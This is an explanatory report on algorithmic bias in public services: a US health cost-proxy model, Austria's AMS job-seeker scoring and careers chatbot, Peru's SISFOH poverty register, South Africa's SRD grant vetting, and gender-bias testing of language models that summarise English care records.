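Singh and Ramamurthy (2019), in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, used a nationally representative American survey and found the same bias in care management models trained on medical expenses, so the problem is not limited to one hospital or product. Simple statistical corrections reduced the bias significantly.

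*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that standard validity tests would have passed the original algorithm's use of cost, because cost is a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much care people use. Some newer checks examine the label itself. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, first tried on models that predict hospital readmission, includes a check on whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs or outcomes. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reports that the statistical method AEquity could identify the skewed cost label with data on only 1,024 patients. Many hospitals have enough patients to try this before they adopt a tool, provided their records contain a better label to compare with cost. However, according to *Evaluating Algorithmic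 Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, there is no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking models in use.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much a model's inputs matter once its target is wrong. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes a later guide by Obermeyer and co-authors, which states that a model that predicts a biased proxy will be biased whatever its inputs. If the target is right, according to the guide, including race may even improve the predictions.

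*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) qualifies this advice. It compares simple and complex models for the care management problem, all trained to predict future costs, by how well they find patients who will have at least three chronic diseases. It concludes that when only a proxy label is available, leaving out some features can make a model both better at predicting need and more equitable. This makes sense if those features mostly reflect how often people use health care. The bias evaluation checklist mentions a stroke model in which colon cancer screening and sinusitis helped to predict strokes, apparently because they identified people who saw doctors often.

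### American rules in 2026

Section 1557 of the federal Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation explicitly extends this ban to "patient care decision support tools". According to the law firm McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, these include tools that assess patients' health or determine their eligibility, but not software for tasks such as scheduling. The regulation probably covers an algorithm that prompts doctors to consider patients for extra care.

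Under section 92.210 of the regulation, hospitals and other covered organisations must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure a protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. This duty is poorly suited to label bias. A hospital would have had to identify the care management algorithm because it used age and sex, although neither explains the racial gap. A cost model without such inputs could fall outside this duty, though the general ban on discrimination would still apply to it.

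In October 2025 a federal court struck down the regulation's provisions on gender identity. Section 92.210 was not among them, and the rest of the regulation remains in force (Federal Register, 2026). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) said in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections on race, age and disability.

In July, however, HHS ended liability for *disparate impact* under its rules for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in all federally funded programmes. Disparate impact is roughly the American counterpart of indirect discrimination. HHS will still consider statistical disparities, but only alongside other evidence of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) notes that the change is limited to Title VI, under which individuals already could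 not sue over disparate impact.

Section 92.210 is therefore still in force, but it is unclear whether HHS would use it against a tool like this one. The developer had left race out, and nothing in the study suggests that the developer meant to disadvantage Black patients. The section also does not expressly require a hospital to justify a tool's label before using the tool, whereas Canada and the EU impose some of their duties before use.

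## Austria's scoring of job seekers

Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), wanted to know which unemployed people would find work, and its model predicted that with fair accuracy. The AMS therefore largely avoided the American health programme's mistake of predicting the wrong thing. Critics objected instead that people who already had the worst chances of getting a job could get less help finding one.

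AMS began developing the model in 2016 and started testing it in November 2018. Its official name was the Labour Market Opportunities Assistance System (AMAS), but Austrians usually called it the "AMS algorithm". AMS planned to launch it nationwide in July 2020. In April, AMS's *Antrag gemäß §§ 2,3 Auskunftspflichtgesetz vom 4.3.2020* (2020), a reply to a digital rights group, announced a delay because of the coronavirus crisis. The data protection authority then stopped the project before the new launch date of January 2021, so most of the dispute is about what the system would have done.

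### Two predictions and three groups

The research company Synthesis built the model, and its staff members Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter explain the method in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (2018). The model estimated each job seeker's chance of getting at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months (the short-term prediction) and at least 180 days within two years (the long-term prediction).

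Anyone whose short-term chance was above 66% went into group A, for good prospects. Anyone whose long-term chance was below 25% went into group C, for poor prospects. Everyone else was in group B.

AMS planned to spend the most on group B. It expected people in group A to find work without much training. People in group C would still have had access to 90–95% of support measures, but not to expensive specialist training, according to the trade publication PPC Land's report on a later court ruling. In written guidance, AMS told its staff that outside providers would take over the intensive counselling of people with poor prospects, freeing advisers' time for the middle group. People under 25 were to get full support whatever their group.

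AMS divided job seekers this way to save money. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, a 2020 study by Allhutter and colleagues based on AMS and government documents, describes an agency with more job seekers, a stagnating budget and a ministry that hoped for savings. AMS said that, in its experience, expensive programmes did not significantly improve the chances of people in groups A and C, and the fairness of the scheme depends heavily on whether that is true.

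### The published formula

The model was a logistic regression, an old and simple statistical method. Each characteristic adds points to a person's total or takes points away, and a formula turns the total *s* into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The model had 96 versions, one for each combination of the two predictions, 12 stages of unemployment and four types of job seeker, grouped by how complete their employment records were. Synthesis published the points for one version, the short-term prediction at the start of unemployment for people with a complete four-year record.

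The calculation starts from a reference person with 0.10 points, which gives him a 52% chance. He is an Austrian man under 30 with no more than compulsory schooling, no health impairment and no care duties. He works in services in the most favourable type of region, has been employed for at least three quarters of the past four years and did not register as unemployed in that time. The table's last column applies the formula to someone who differs from him only in the characteristic listed, except in the last row, where the person is a woman with care duties.

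| Characteristic | Points | Resulting chance |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | −0.14 | 49% |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 | 49% |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 | 35% |
| Citizen of another EU country | +0.16 | 56% |
| Citizen of a non-EU country | −0.05 | 51% |
| Health impairment | −0.67 | 36% |
| Care duties (counted for women only) | −0.15 | 45% |

The care penalty applied only to women. Synthesis counted 81,000 possible profiles, and there would have been 108,000 if men's profiles could also have included care duties. AMS justified the difference with its data, in which care duties had very little effect on men's job prospects. That may well be right on average, presumably because mothers more often cut their hours or stop work. But it meant that a father raising his children alone got the same score as an otherwise identical man without children.

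The deduction for being a woman looks small compared with those for age and health. It covers only the difference between a man and a woman who are alike in everything else the model counts. Anyone who was employed for less than three quarters of the past four years loses another 0.74 points, and this could include a woman who took a long break to look after children. Among people with complete records, 39% of men's cases but only 21% of women's fell into group A at the start of unemployment.

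The points also don't show cause and effect. People who had registered as unemployed in three or four of the past four years gained 1.98 points, probably because many of them were seasonal workers whose employers take them back every year. People who had attended an AMS training course lost 0.21 points, more likely because AMS had sent people on courses when they were struggling to find work than because the courses harmed them.

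### Two job seekers who differ only in sex

Markus and Anna are invented. Both are 35, Austrian and trained through an apprenticeship (+0.28), and both work in services. They live in a region of type 3 on the model's five-type scale (−0.18). Each was employed for most of the past four years and registered as unemployed in one of them (+0.65), for less than six months and without attending a course. Markus's total is:

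0.10 − 0.13 + 0.28 − 0.18 + 0.65 = 0.72

This gives Markus a 67.3% chance. Anna's total is 0.14 points lower, at 0.58, which gives her a 64.1% chance. The threshold is 66%, so Markus is in group A and Anna is in group B. If both have a small child to look after, Anna's chance falls to 60.6%, while Markus's stays at 67.3%.

But group B gets more help than group A, so the lower score helps Anna in this example. A lower score can only do harm near the boundary between groups B and C, where a few points less would move a woman into group C and take away her chance of specialist training. Synthesis's paper does not give the points for the long-term prediction, which determines who falls into group C, so readers can't repeat the calculation for that group.

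### How an accurate score could deepen a disadvantage

The critics' argument, which Allhutter and colleagues develop in detail, can be put in three premises and a conclusion:

1. The model accurately describes a labour market in which some groups are worse off, partly because employers have discriminated against them.
2. AMS uses this description to decide who gets which support.
3. People with the lowest scores get less of the most expensive support.
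4. So members of the groups that were already worse off will more often get less support, and their disadvantage may grow.

The claim of accuracy is reasonably well supported. Of the cases with complete records that the model initially put in group C, 85% missed the long-term target, with similar rates for men (85%) and women (84%). Still, the model was wrong in about 1,400 of the roughly 8,500 group C cases involving women. Synthesis published such figures for only a few of the model's versions.

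The 0.14 points could reflect employers' prejudice, a lack of childcare, shorter working hours or all of these, so it is less clear how much of the pattern is discrimination. AMS was legally allowed to collect data on how employers recruit, but Allhutter and colleagues report that it did not use any in the model. The formula therefore treats nearly all labour-market problems as characteristics of the job seeker.

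AMS would almost certainly have used the scores to allocate support, since that was their purpose. Advisers could change a person's group, but in Poland, where employment offices had a similar system, counsellors hardly ever did so. According to *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, a study of the same model, the Austrian system was also meant to help advisers assess each person as quickly as possible and so handle more cases. Advisers under pressure to work quickly have little reason to question a score.

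The share of people who would have received less support depends on whose records one looks at. At the start of unemployment, only 5% of women and 3% of men with complete records were in group C. In Vienna, the share was 29% among people with gaps in their employment history. Holl and colleagues mention people returning to work after a break as an example of those with such gaps, so the 5% figure probably leaves out many mothers. Among people with a migration background, 31% were in group C after six months of unemployment. AMS acknowledged that the proportion of refugees in group C was high.

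If cutting support makes people in group C less likely to find work, the next version of the model will learn from those outcomes and give similar people lower scores. This feedback loop would not show up in the accuracy figures, which would improve because more people in group C would remain unemployed, as predicted. On a related problem, the Austrian Ombudsman Board argued that if the predictions for people with poor prospects were correct, the support AMS had been giving them had not improved their chances.

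### The reply from AMS

AMS answered that the score reflected the "harsh reality" of the labour market and did not create it. This argument has some merit, because leaving sex out of the formula would not have made employers treat women any better, and it would have given advisers less reason to notice that a woman needed extra help.

AMS also pointed out that the middle group, B, would get the most support. Its published figures strengthen this reply, since subtracting groups A and C from the total leaves 74% of women's cases in group B, compared with 58% of men's. AMS added that it had set the thresholds to put most doubtful cases in group B, so that fewer people would lose support by mistake.

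Women also had a kind of quota, because a separate policy required AMS to fund men and women equally. AMS cited policies like this as protection against any discrimination by the algorithm. But the policy had ended by the time Allhutter and colleagues published their study, which shows that a safeguard outside the software can be removed without any change to the software itself.

AMS had compared the scores with its advisers' judgements and found the advisers more pessimistic. If that finding is right, some job seekers might have done better with the model than without it. Allhutter and colleagues suggest that the advisers may simply have been more cautious about the risk of long-term unemployment.

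The reply is convincing for women with complete records as a group, but much weaker for people with several disadvantages at once. A 55-year-old with a health impairment loses 1.37 points in the short-term formula even before it counts work history. If the long-term formula is similar, such people are the most likely to fall into group C, and funding men and women equally would not help the older men among them.

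Any unfairness comes from the rule that people with very poor prospects should get less support, not from the low scores themselves. If AMS had given the most expensive training to the people with the lowest scores, the same formula would have directed extra money to older people, people in poor health and mothers.

### Whether training is wasted on people with poor prospects

AMS defended that rule by claiming that expensive programmes do little for group C. It could not test this claim with its model, which predicted people's chances of finding work and not how much a course would improve them. Suppose 50 of 100 people in group B find a job without a course and 58 with one, while in group C 15 of 100 do so without a course and 25 with one. Most people in group C remain unemployed even after the course, but it gets ten more of them into work, compared with eight more in group B. An agency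 that wanted the most jobs for its money should then train group C first.

The clearest test would be for AMS to offer places on the same courses to randomly chosen people in both groups and compare how many found work with and without an offer. AMS would also need to publish who received which courses before and after the model's introduction, by sex, age, citizenship and health, and how often advisers changed a person's group. Some of this might eventually have become public, because the labour ministry (BMASGK) promised in its leaflet *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem* (2019) that a recognised research institute would observe how the system worked in practice and report regularly.

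The best available evidence goes against AMS. *Algorithmic Profiling*, an evaluation published by the Austrian Institute of Economic Research (WIFO), found that moving resources from people with low prospects to people with medium prospects would not bring the expected efficiency gains, and found no systematic evidence that programmes were less effective for the low group. This does not prove that every course works equally well for everyone, but it was up to AMS to justify withholding training. WIFO had also examined the question in Eppel, Huemer and colleagues (2022), *Die Eignung des AMS-Profiling als Instrument für einen effektiveren Einsatz arbeitsmarktpolitischer Maßnahmen*. The Vienna Chamber of Labour and the trade union federation commissioned that study. Both represent employees, so they were not neutral about the answer.

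### Five years in the courts

The courts dealt instead with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 generally bans decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person, but a national law can allow exceptions if it contains suitable safeguards.

In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned AMS from using the system from January 2021, unless a suitable legal basis existed by then. It argued that no law specifically allowed this kind of profiling. It also considered the scores automated decisions, even though advisers had the final say, because only internal guidelines guaranteed this and some advisers might simply adopt the score.

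AMS appealed, and in December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban. The court held that the employment service law allowed AMS to process the data and that advisers, not the system, made the decisions.

The authority took the case to the Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), which overturned that judgment in December 2023. Two weeks earlier, the EU's Court of Justice had ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose low scores led banks to refuse loans in almost all cases. The EU court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else's decision depends heavily on it. The Austrian judges applied the same test to AMS. They reasoned that training and guidelines might show that advisers did not rely on the score alone, but that the score could still be decisive. The lower court had not established how advisers would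 use the score, so it had to rehear the case. The judges also noted that the employment service law contained no provision permitting the system if it counted as an automated decision.

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for AMS. According to PPC Land, the court found that advisers always spoke to the job seeker before assessing her chances and had to depart from the score where their own judgement differed. The software could not overwrite their corrections, and offices monitored how often advisers made them. The court saw no sign that advisers would ignore these rules and treat the score as decisive. This is a reasonable reading of the rules, but advisers had never had to use the system nationwide, and the Polish experience suggests that allowing advisers to disagree with a score is not enough to ensure that they do.

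The ruling is the latest known decision in the case. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, explains in *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) that the ruling does not allow an ordinary appeal, although the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one. Eurofound adds that the decision supports continued use of the tool. However, the head of AMS, Johannes Kopf, said that the agency had to delete everything connected with the system in autumn 2020 and lost almost all of an investment of about €2.5 million. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that he does not plan to revive the system and thinks that today one would probably use AI instead of regression.

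The litigation was about data protection, so these judgments did not settle whether the formula discriminated against women. Because the model used sex itself rather than a proxy, a woman who fell into group C only because of the points deducted for her sex might have had a claim for direct discrimination, which an agency can rarely justify.

### A chatbot for career advice

At the start of 2024, AMS introduced the Berufsinfomat, a chatbot that answers questions about occupations and training. AMS developed it with the company Goodguys, using the language model behind ChatGPT. In the interview *Mit unserem KI-Tool AMS-Berufsinfomat*, Thomas Mader, who is responsible for careers information at AMS, describes it as a powerful answer to the challenges of AI.

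Users soon complained that the chatbot, the Berufsinfomat, recommended science courses to men and humanities courses to women. OECD's *Austrian Employment Chatbot Reproduces Gender Bias* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that these complaints prompted efforts to correct the answers. Prietl (2024) also cites the chatbot in an article on how AI can disadvantage women.

The complaints do not show how often this happened. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so it could be a coincidence that one man was told to study physics and one woman philosophy. A proper test would put the same questions to the chatbot many times, changing only the sex of the person asking, and count the recommendations. Researchers have used this method on language models that summarise care records in England.

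The older model was easier to criticise because Synthesis had published its deduction of 0.14 points for women. The chatbot has no such number. Any associations it makes with men and women come from the text its language model learned from, and AMS can discover them only by testing the answers, ideally again after every update. The chatbot may also influence people earlier, because it can affect which occupation a woman chooses, whereas the old model scored her after she already had one. AMS's records will later contain only her choice, not the advice that led to it.

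## Peru's household register and the definition of poverty

AMS could check its predictions against whether job seekers found work in time, but no later event shows whether a family was poor. A government has to define poverty before it can count the poor, and Peru has built its definition into a system that several of its main welfare programmes share.

Peru's household register is the Sistema de Focalización de Hogares (SISFOH), or Household Targeting System. Torres López (2025), in *Uncovering algorithmic harm in Peru's pension program*, describes it as automated but not AI in its most advanced form. She directs Salud con Lupa, a Peruvian newsroom that investigated why older people were losing their pensions. Some academics call SISFOH AI, and it does use data to predict how poor a household is.

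### From a survey form to a poverty class

An ordinary means test checks what a household earns, which is difficult in a country where many people work informally and have no pay slips. Peru therefore uses a *proxy means test*, which estimates poverty from things officials can see or look up. Typically, economists survey a sample of households in detail, calculate which of these things go with low spending or income, and apply the resulting formula to everyone else. According to GIJN's *Investigating Missing Pensions*, Salud con Lupa's account of its work for a network of investigative journalists, the World Bank has promoted the method since the 1990s and Peru adopted it in 2004.

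Local offices send interviewers to ask households about their type of housing, basic services such as water, and the goods they own. The system combines the answers with administrative records. *AI drifting and converting emergency policies* (Gualdi and Ong, 2025) lists vehicle ownership, private health insurance, salary and electricity consumption as the critical factors. An algorithm then classifies each household as "not poor", "poor" or "very poor".

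Many programmes use these classes, including Pensión 65, which supports older people in extreme poverty; Juntos, which pays poor families with children; and Contigo, which supports people with severe disabilities. A former minister told Gualdi and Ong that people who wanted welfare "had to stick with SISFOH". Sharing one register saves each programme from running its own survey, but a household put in the wrong class can miss out on several kinds of help.

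### A poor household in a brick house

Elena is a hypothetical 74-year-old widow who lives in Lima with her son and grandson. Her son has lost his factory job and sells sweets on buses. The three live on 600 soles a month, or 200 each. The formula below, also hypothetical, predicts a household's monthly spending per person. The household counts as very poor if the prediction is below 250 soles, poor if it is from 250 to 449, and not poor if it is 450 or more.

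| On record | Soles |
|---|---|
| Starting amount | 200 |
| Brick walls | +100 |
| Family owns the home | +60 |
| Refrigerator | +40 |
| High electricity use | +80 |
| Predicted spending per person | 480 |

The result is "not poor". Two of the entries are misleading, because the house belongs to a cousin abroad and the electricity meter also serves the family next door. If Elena gets both corrected, the prediction falls to 340 soles and her household becomes "poor". Although every entry is now true, she still can't get a pension reserved for the very poor. The walls and the refrigerator date from when her son had a wage, and they don't help the family buy food now.

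Now suppose the son finds a job and the household's income rises to 1,800 soles, or 600 per person, but he gives his mother nothing. The household is then correctly classified as "not poor", even though Elena herself is poor. SISFOH cannot record this difference because it assesses the household as a single unit. Whether the state should assess households or individuals is a value judgement that better data would not settle.

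### Who the system misses

Salud con Lupa's journalists filed 16 information requests and found that more than 81,000 older people lost Pensión 65 and later got it back between 2020 and June 2025. GIJN presents this as clear evidence that the programme should never have removed them. That is probably true of many, particularly those who had to appeal, but some may have lost their eligibility and regained it when their circumstances changed. The figure also leaves out people who never got the pension back or never received it, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate.

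Some removals had little to do with the formula. Peru's Comptroller General, the state auditor, documented cases in which offices removed older people after unverified reports that they had died, and those people had to prove they were alive. The journalists also found that interviewers often lacked training and supervision, and even a perfect formula can misclassify a household if the interviewer misunderstands who owns the house.

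Other failures come from what the formula measures. The journalists report that SISFOH does not reliably identify extreme poverty in cities, where a poor family may have electricity and solid walls, and that it misses older people whose relatives neglect them. They suspect that the government has put more effort into keeping out people who don't need help than into reaching those who do.

Gualdi and Ong cite the Comptroller General's finding that Peru misallocated its first pandemic subsidy in nearly 10% of cases. This figure counts both families wrongly paid and families wrongly excluded, as a share of recipients, so it does not show what proportion of families in need got nothing. In *Social Protection Rights in the Age of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Frota (2026), who works on social protection at the International Labour Office, cites a review which found that proxy means tests may miss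 more than 70% of the people they are meant to reach. The review covers such tests in general, so Peru's rate could be considerably better or worse.

Part of the problem is that many families live just above or below the poverty line, and their incomes change a lot from month to month. Frota notes that machine learning has improved accuracy in Togo and Indonesia, but that the data still go out of date and families cross the line between surveys. In 2025 the World Bank approved a $55 million loan to modernise Peru's household registry, partly with AI tools. More current records would help Elena when her son loses his job, but not when he has a job and keeps the money.

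### Why governments target

The main argument for targeting is that money is limited. Suppose a country of 10 million people, 2 million of them poor, has 1 billion soles to give away. If it pays everyone, each person gets 100 soles and the poor receive 200 million in total. If it uses an inaccurate test to select 2 million people, of whom only 1.2 million are poor, each gets 500 soles and the poor receive 600 million. The test triples the amount that reaches poor people but leaves 800,000 of them with nothing. The better choice depends on how much weight one gives to those 800,000 people and on how much the test costs to run.

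The other argument is that if a mayor's staff decided which families are poor instead, they could favour relatives and supporters, and a family without connections would have few grounds to challenge the decision. Frota accepts that digital systems can correct a bureaucratic bias towards people who have connections and can read and write well.

Colombia's experience with its own household classification system, Sisbén, shows how hard it is to allow helpful discretion while preventing abuse. National officials see the system as protection against manipulation by local staff and applicants. Local staff, who visit the homes, doubt that it captures need accurately, and some adjust what they enter to help people get a better classification. National officials cannot easily tell whether an interviewer did this out of compassion or to favor a relative.

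These are good reasons to have some common standard, but they do not show that it should use electricity bills or be difficult to change.

### The argument for value lock-in

Cordella and Gualdi (2026) argue in *AI public value creation* that SISFOH has made Peru's standard difficult to change. They start from a model by the management scholar Mark Moore, in which public managers must balance what is valuable to the public, what is politically legitimate and what their organisation can do. In their view, AI alters all three.

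First, turning people's lives into data makes a political choice look objective. Peru's congress could debate whether a woman whose employed son gives her nothing deserves a pension. Once that choice is part of a formula, an official tells Elena only that her household is "not poor", which sounds like a measurement.

Standard classes then narrow what counts as need. SISFOH estimates monetary poverty, which leaves out loneliness and the need for daily care. GIJN describes an index for older people, designed by the Peruvian researcher Jonathan Clausen, that also covers health and social connectedness. An office that adopted it would probably classify a different set of people as poor.

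Finally, automated processing applies rules rigidly where officials could use discretion. Frota gives the example of Serbia, where a register introduced in 2022 excluded an estimated 22,000 to 27,000 people from support. Some exclusions were based on records that still listed cars the owners had long since sold for scrap, and in one case a donation for a funeral was counted as income. Social workers could have spotted such mistakes on home visits, but the new system restricted their freedom to check.

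Cordella and Gualdi call the combined result *algorithmic public value lock-in*: a definition of value that could have been different becomes embedded in "durable technical infrastructures resistant to democratic revision". SISFOH illustrates why this might happen. If the government changed the weight given to owning a refrigerator, households could gain or lose eligibility for several programmes at once, and each ministry would have to work out the cost. The London School of Economics' summary of the study, *How algorithms shape who the state sees*, concludes that governments need not avoid AI but should keep such systems open to revision and democratic challenge.

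### What the pandemic showed

Peru's government came under strong pressure to change its definition of poverty during the coronavirus lockdown. It quickly created a one-off payment of 380 soles, about $110, for urban households that SISFOH had classed as poor or very poor. But a street trader who was "not poor" at the last survey could suddenly lose all her income. Gualdi and Ong call this *drift*, meaning that a policy stays formally the same while changed circumstances alter its effects. Officials kept the old classes partly because they knew the system well and partly because much else depended on it.

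The government then used SISFOH's data to identify people who were classified as not poor but had lost their work. For a later payment, according to one former minister, it took the national identity register, removed everyone who still had a formal job and paid the rest. Gualdi and Ong call this "reverse targeting", and it continued until the payments reached almost everyone.

This episode offers evidence both for and against lock-in. The ministers never rewrote SISFOH's classes, even in an emergency. But they stopped letting those classes decide who got help once that became politically unacceptable, so the definition did not constrain them very tightly. Such exceptions may be easier to make in a crisis. If an older woman loses her pension in an ordinary year, there is no lockdown to make her case urgent.

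This account relies mainly on interviews with six people who had helped to design or run the policies, including three former ministers. One said that Peru could not have designed the emergency policy without SISFOH. That may be right, but people who built a system are not the best judges of whether it was necessary. The 2026 study examines the same system and shares an author, so it is not independent confirmation.

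A single case can show in detail how a definition might become hard to change, but not how common this is or how much of the difficulty comes from the software. Tight budgets and civil servants' habits can keep even paper-based rules in place for decades. A South African case is a better test because people there tried to overturn an automated definition.

### South Africa's automated vetting in court

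In May 2020 South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant for adults of working age with little or no income. It now pays 370 rand a month, about $23. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) vets applicants by checking government databases for signs of other support and asking banks whether more than 624 rand came into the applicant's account that month. The regulations also call this a proxy means test, though it doesn't consider housing materials or possessions such as refrigerators.

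Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April, when new regulations took effect. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes the decline in recipients to the updated digital application process. The regulations also set the income limit at just 350 rand, which explains part of the decline too. The government raised the limit to 624 rand later that year, after a lawsuit.

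The think tank Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the rules in court, with affidavits from 79 applicants. They largely won in January 2025, when the court declared both the database checks and the bank checks unconstitutional (Twala, 2025, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*).

Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable. People stayed on the student aid or unemployment insurance lists after they had stopped receiving benefits. The applicants cited a 2021 report suggesting that the state wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, about 35%. That estimate predates the 2022 rules.

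Suppose an unemployed man's sister sends him 700 rand to buy medicine for their mother. The bank check counts the deposit as his income, and he loses that month's grant. Judge Leonard Twala ruled that income means money someone regularly receives from work, business or investments. Gifts and other support count only if they are regular and the person has a legal right to them, so the man's income would be zero.

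The National Treasury had argued that no other method could prove a person's means as reliably, and that leaving out such payments could cost up to 60 billion rand a year. Twala agreed that the state needs safeguards against fraud and waste. But he found that the state had kept the bank check partly to reduce the number of recipients and save money, which the Treasury denied. If he is right, bad data was not the only reason eligible people were excluded.

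He also struck down a rule that barred applicants from submitting new evidence on appeal. Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports the campaigners' figure that 99% of appeals fail. A high failure rate is much weaker evidence that most of the original decisions were right if the people hearing the appeals may look only at the information that led to the refusal.

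### Does the ruling disprove lock-in?

The case shows that a court can reconsider a definition applied by an automated system. Twala replaced the state's definition of income in one sentence. But the campaigners had advantages that Peruvians may not have. South Africa's constitution guarantees social assistance to people who can't support themselves, and the income limit and the checks were written in public regulations that lawyers could challenge. A weight inside a statistical formula is harder to challenge. Frota notes that households rarely know such formulas or find them too complex to dispute, and that Colombia kept some of Sisbén's parameters confidential.

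The ruling has also changed little so far. *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2025) reported in March 2025 that Twala himself had allowed the state to appeal. When the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026, SASSA was still checking bank accounts every month. The state's lawyer told the judges that replacing the automated process with human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis", because about 15 million people are on the system (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*).

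Cordella and Gualdi have this kind of resistance in mind, and the workload behind it is real. If a clerk needed ten minutes per person, checking 15 million people every month would take more than 15,000 full-time staff. Checking them once a year would take about 1,300. The need for automation therefore comes largely from the decision to reassess everyone monthly, and South Africa runs its other means-tested grants without the automated bank check.

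The data is a further obstacle, because a bank can report that 700 rand arrived but not whether the money was a wage, a loan or cash for someone else's medicine. Checking for regular deposits over several months would get closer to Twala's definition, but it would not show whether the recipient had a legal right to the money. The state's broad definition of income was the easiest for its software to apply.

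Even so, much of the resistance is about money. The Treasury told the appeal judges that the changes the campaigners want, including a larger grant and a higher income limit, could cost between 93 and 139 billion rand a year. The campaigners' lawyer replied that they were asking for gradual increases, and that the last one, of 20 rand a month, had cost about 2 billion rand. The two sides would have had this dispute even if clerks had done all the vetting on paper, and an appeal would still have delayed reform. South Africa therefore gives some support to a weak version of lock-in, in which software makes a definition slower and more expensive to change, but counts against a strong version, in which democratic institutions can no longer change it.

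The appeal court had still not ruled on 25 November, when Damons (2026) reported in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that about 8 million people were receiving the grant. The government has extended the grant until March 2028 and drafted a permanent replacement with the current grant's rules in mind. The draft is on hold until the judgment, at the Treasury's insistence. If the state loses, officials will have to revise the draft.

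## Language models that summarise care records in England

When an English council assesses an older person's need for care, a social worker describes that need in prose, whereas Peru's register puts each household into one of three classes. Colleagues later use the social worker's record to decide how quickly to act and how much help to give. Councils now use large language models to write or shorten some of these records. The models don't score anyone, but a busy colleague may read only the summary.

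### Why councils use them

There are good reasons to want a tool that summarises care records. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, calls documentation the most time-consuming task in health and long-term care. Electronic records can span decades, too much to read before a visit, and people have suffered avoidable harm because workers did not know about information in the file. When Keir Starmer launched the government's AI plan as prime minister, he said that AI could "almost halve the time social workers spend on paperwork", according to Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns*.

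Some tools summarise notes already on file. Others record and transcribe a conversation, then draft a case note from it. Meers, Leishman and Salter report in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (2026) that dozens of English councils are piloting note-taking tools. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, found 85 local authorities using AI transcription in social care, according to CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

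Newcastle City Council's *Magic Notes* describes one such tool, made by the company Beam. A social worker records a meeting with the other person's consent. Deepgram's speech recognition software transcribes the recording, with OpenAI's Whisper as a backup, and an OpenAI language model drafts a summary. The social worker must check the draft before pasting it into the council's case system. The project covers up to 6,000 hours of conversation in a year.

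### How ordinary text shapes a summary

A language model learns which words are likely to follow others from an enormous amount of general text. It can also pick up people's habits of writing about men and women from that text and reproduce them unprompted. For example, the 2025 review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* describes a study of recommendation letters written by GPT-3.5. The letters for men contained more words about assertiveness and achievement, while those for women contained more words about getting on with others.

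A language model can also introduce gender bias into care summaries through small differences in word choice. Suppose the model gives the word "unable" a 6% chance of following "Mr Smith is" but a 4% chance of following "Mrs Smith is" (these figures are invented). No single summary would look odd, but over thousands of summaries the model would describe more men than women as unable to do things. As with Austria's careers chatbot, only tests of the output would reveal the difference.

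If a model condenses a 400-word note to 50 words, it must leave out most of the details, and the person's sex may affect which ones. Rickman calls it *inclusion bias* when the summaries of a man and a woman with the same needs mention different facts, and *linguistic bias* when they mention the same facts in different words.

BART, an older model, produced a clear case of inclusion bias when it summarised the same note about Mr Smith and about Ms Smith. Both summaries reported that the person had repeatedly said they could manage without help, but only Ms Smith's added that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs".

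### The same person as a man and as a woman

Rickman's test rests on *counterfactual fairness*. A system is counterfactually fair to a woman if it would have produced the same output had she been a man and everything else about her case been identical. In symbols, for every possible output *y*:

P(Ŷ(woman) = y | A = woman, X = x) = P(Ŷ(man) = y | A = woman, X = x)

*A* is the person's actual sex and *X* is everything else in the record. Ŷ(man) is the output the system would produce if the record described the same person as a man. Unlike statistical parity, which compares groups, this condition compares outputs for the same person, so real differences between men's and women's health cannot explain a gap between them.

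The definition suits systems that return a number or a category. Even two summaries of the same note will rarely match word for word, because the models generate text partly at random. Rickman therefore looked for differences in content across many summaries.

Rickman used a London local authority's records on 3,046 older people, which social workers had written between 2010 and 2020. From these he took "pen portraits", short descriptions of a person's needs, and kept those of 200 to 500 words. He removed texts that mentioned domestic violence or would not make sense with the person's sex changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Meta's model Llama 3 then corrected the spelling and wrote a second version of each portrait with the sex changed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" and "her flat" became "his flat". After Rickman discarded pairs whose sentences no longer matched in number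 or length, 617 people remained, 361 of them women. Their average age was 82.5.

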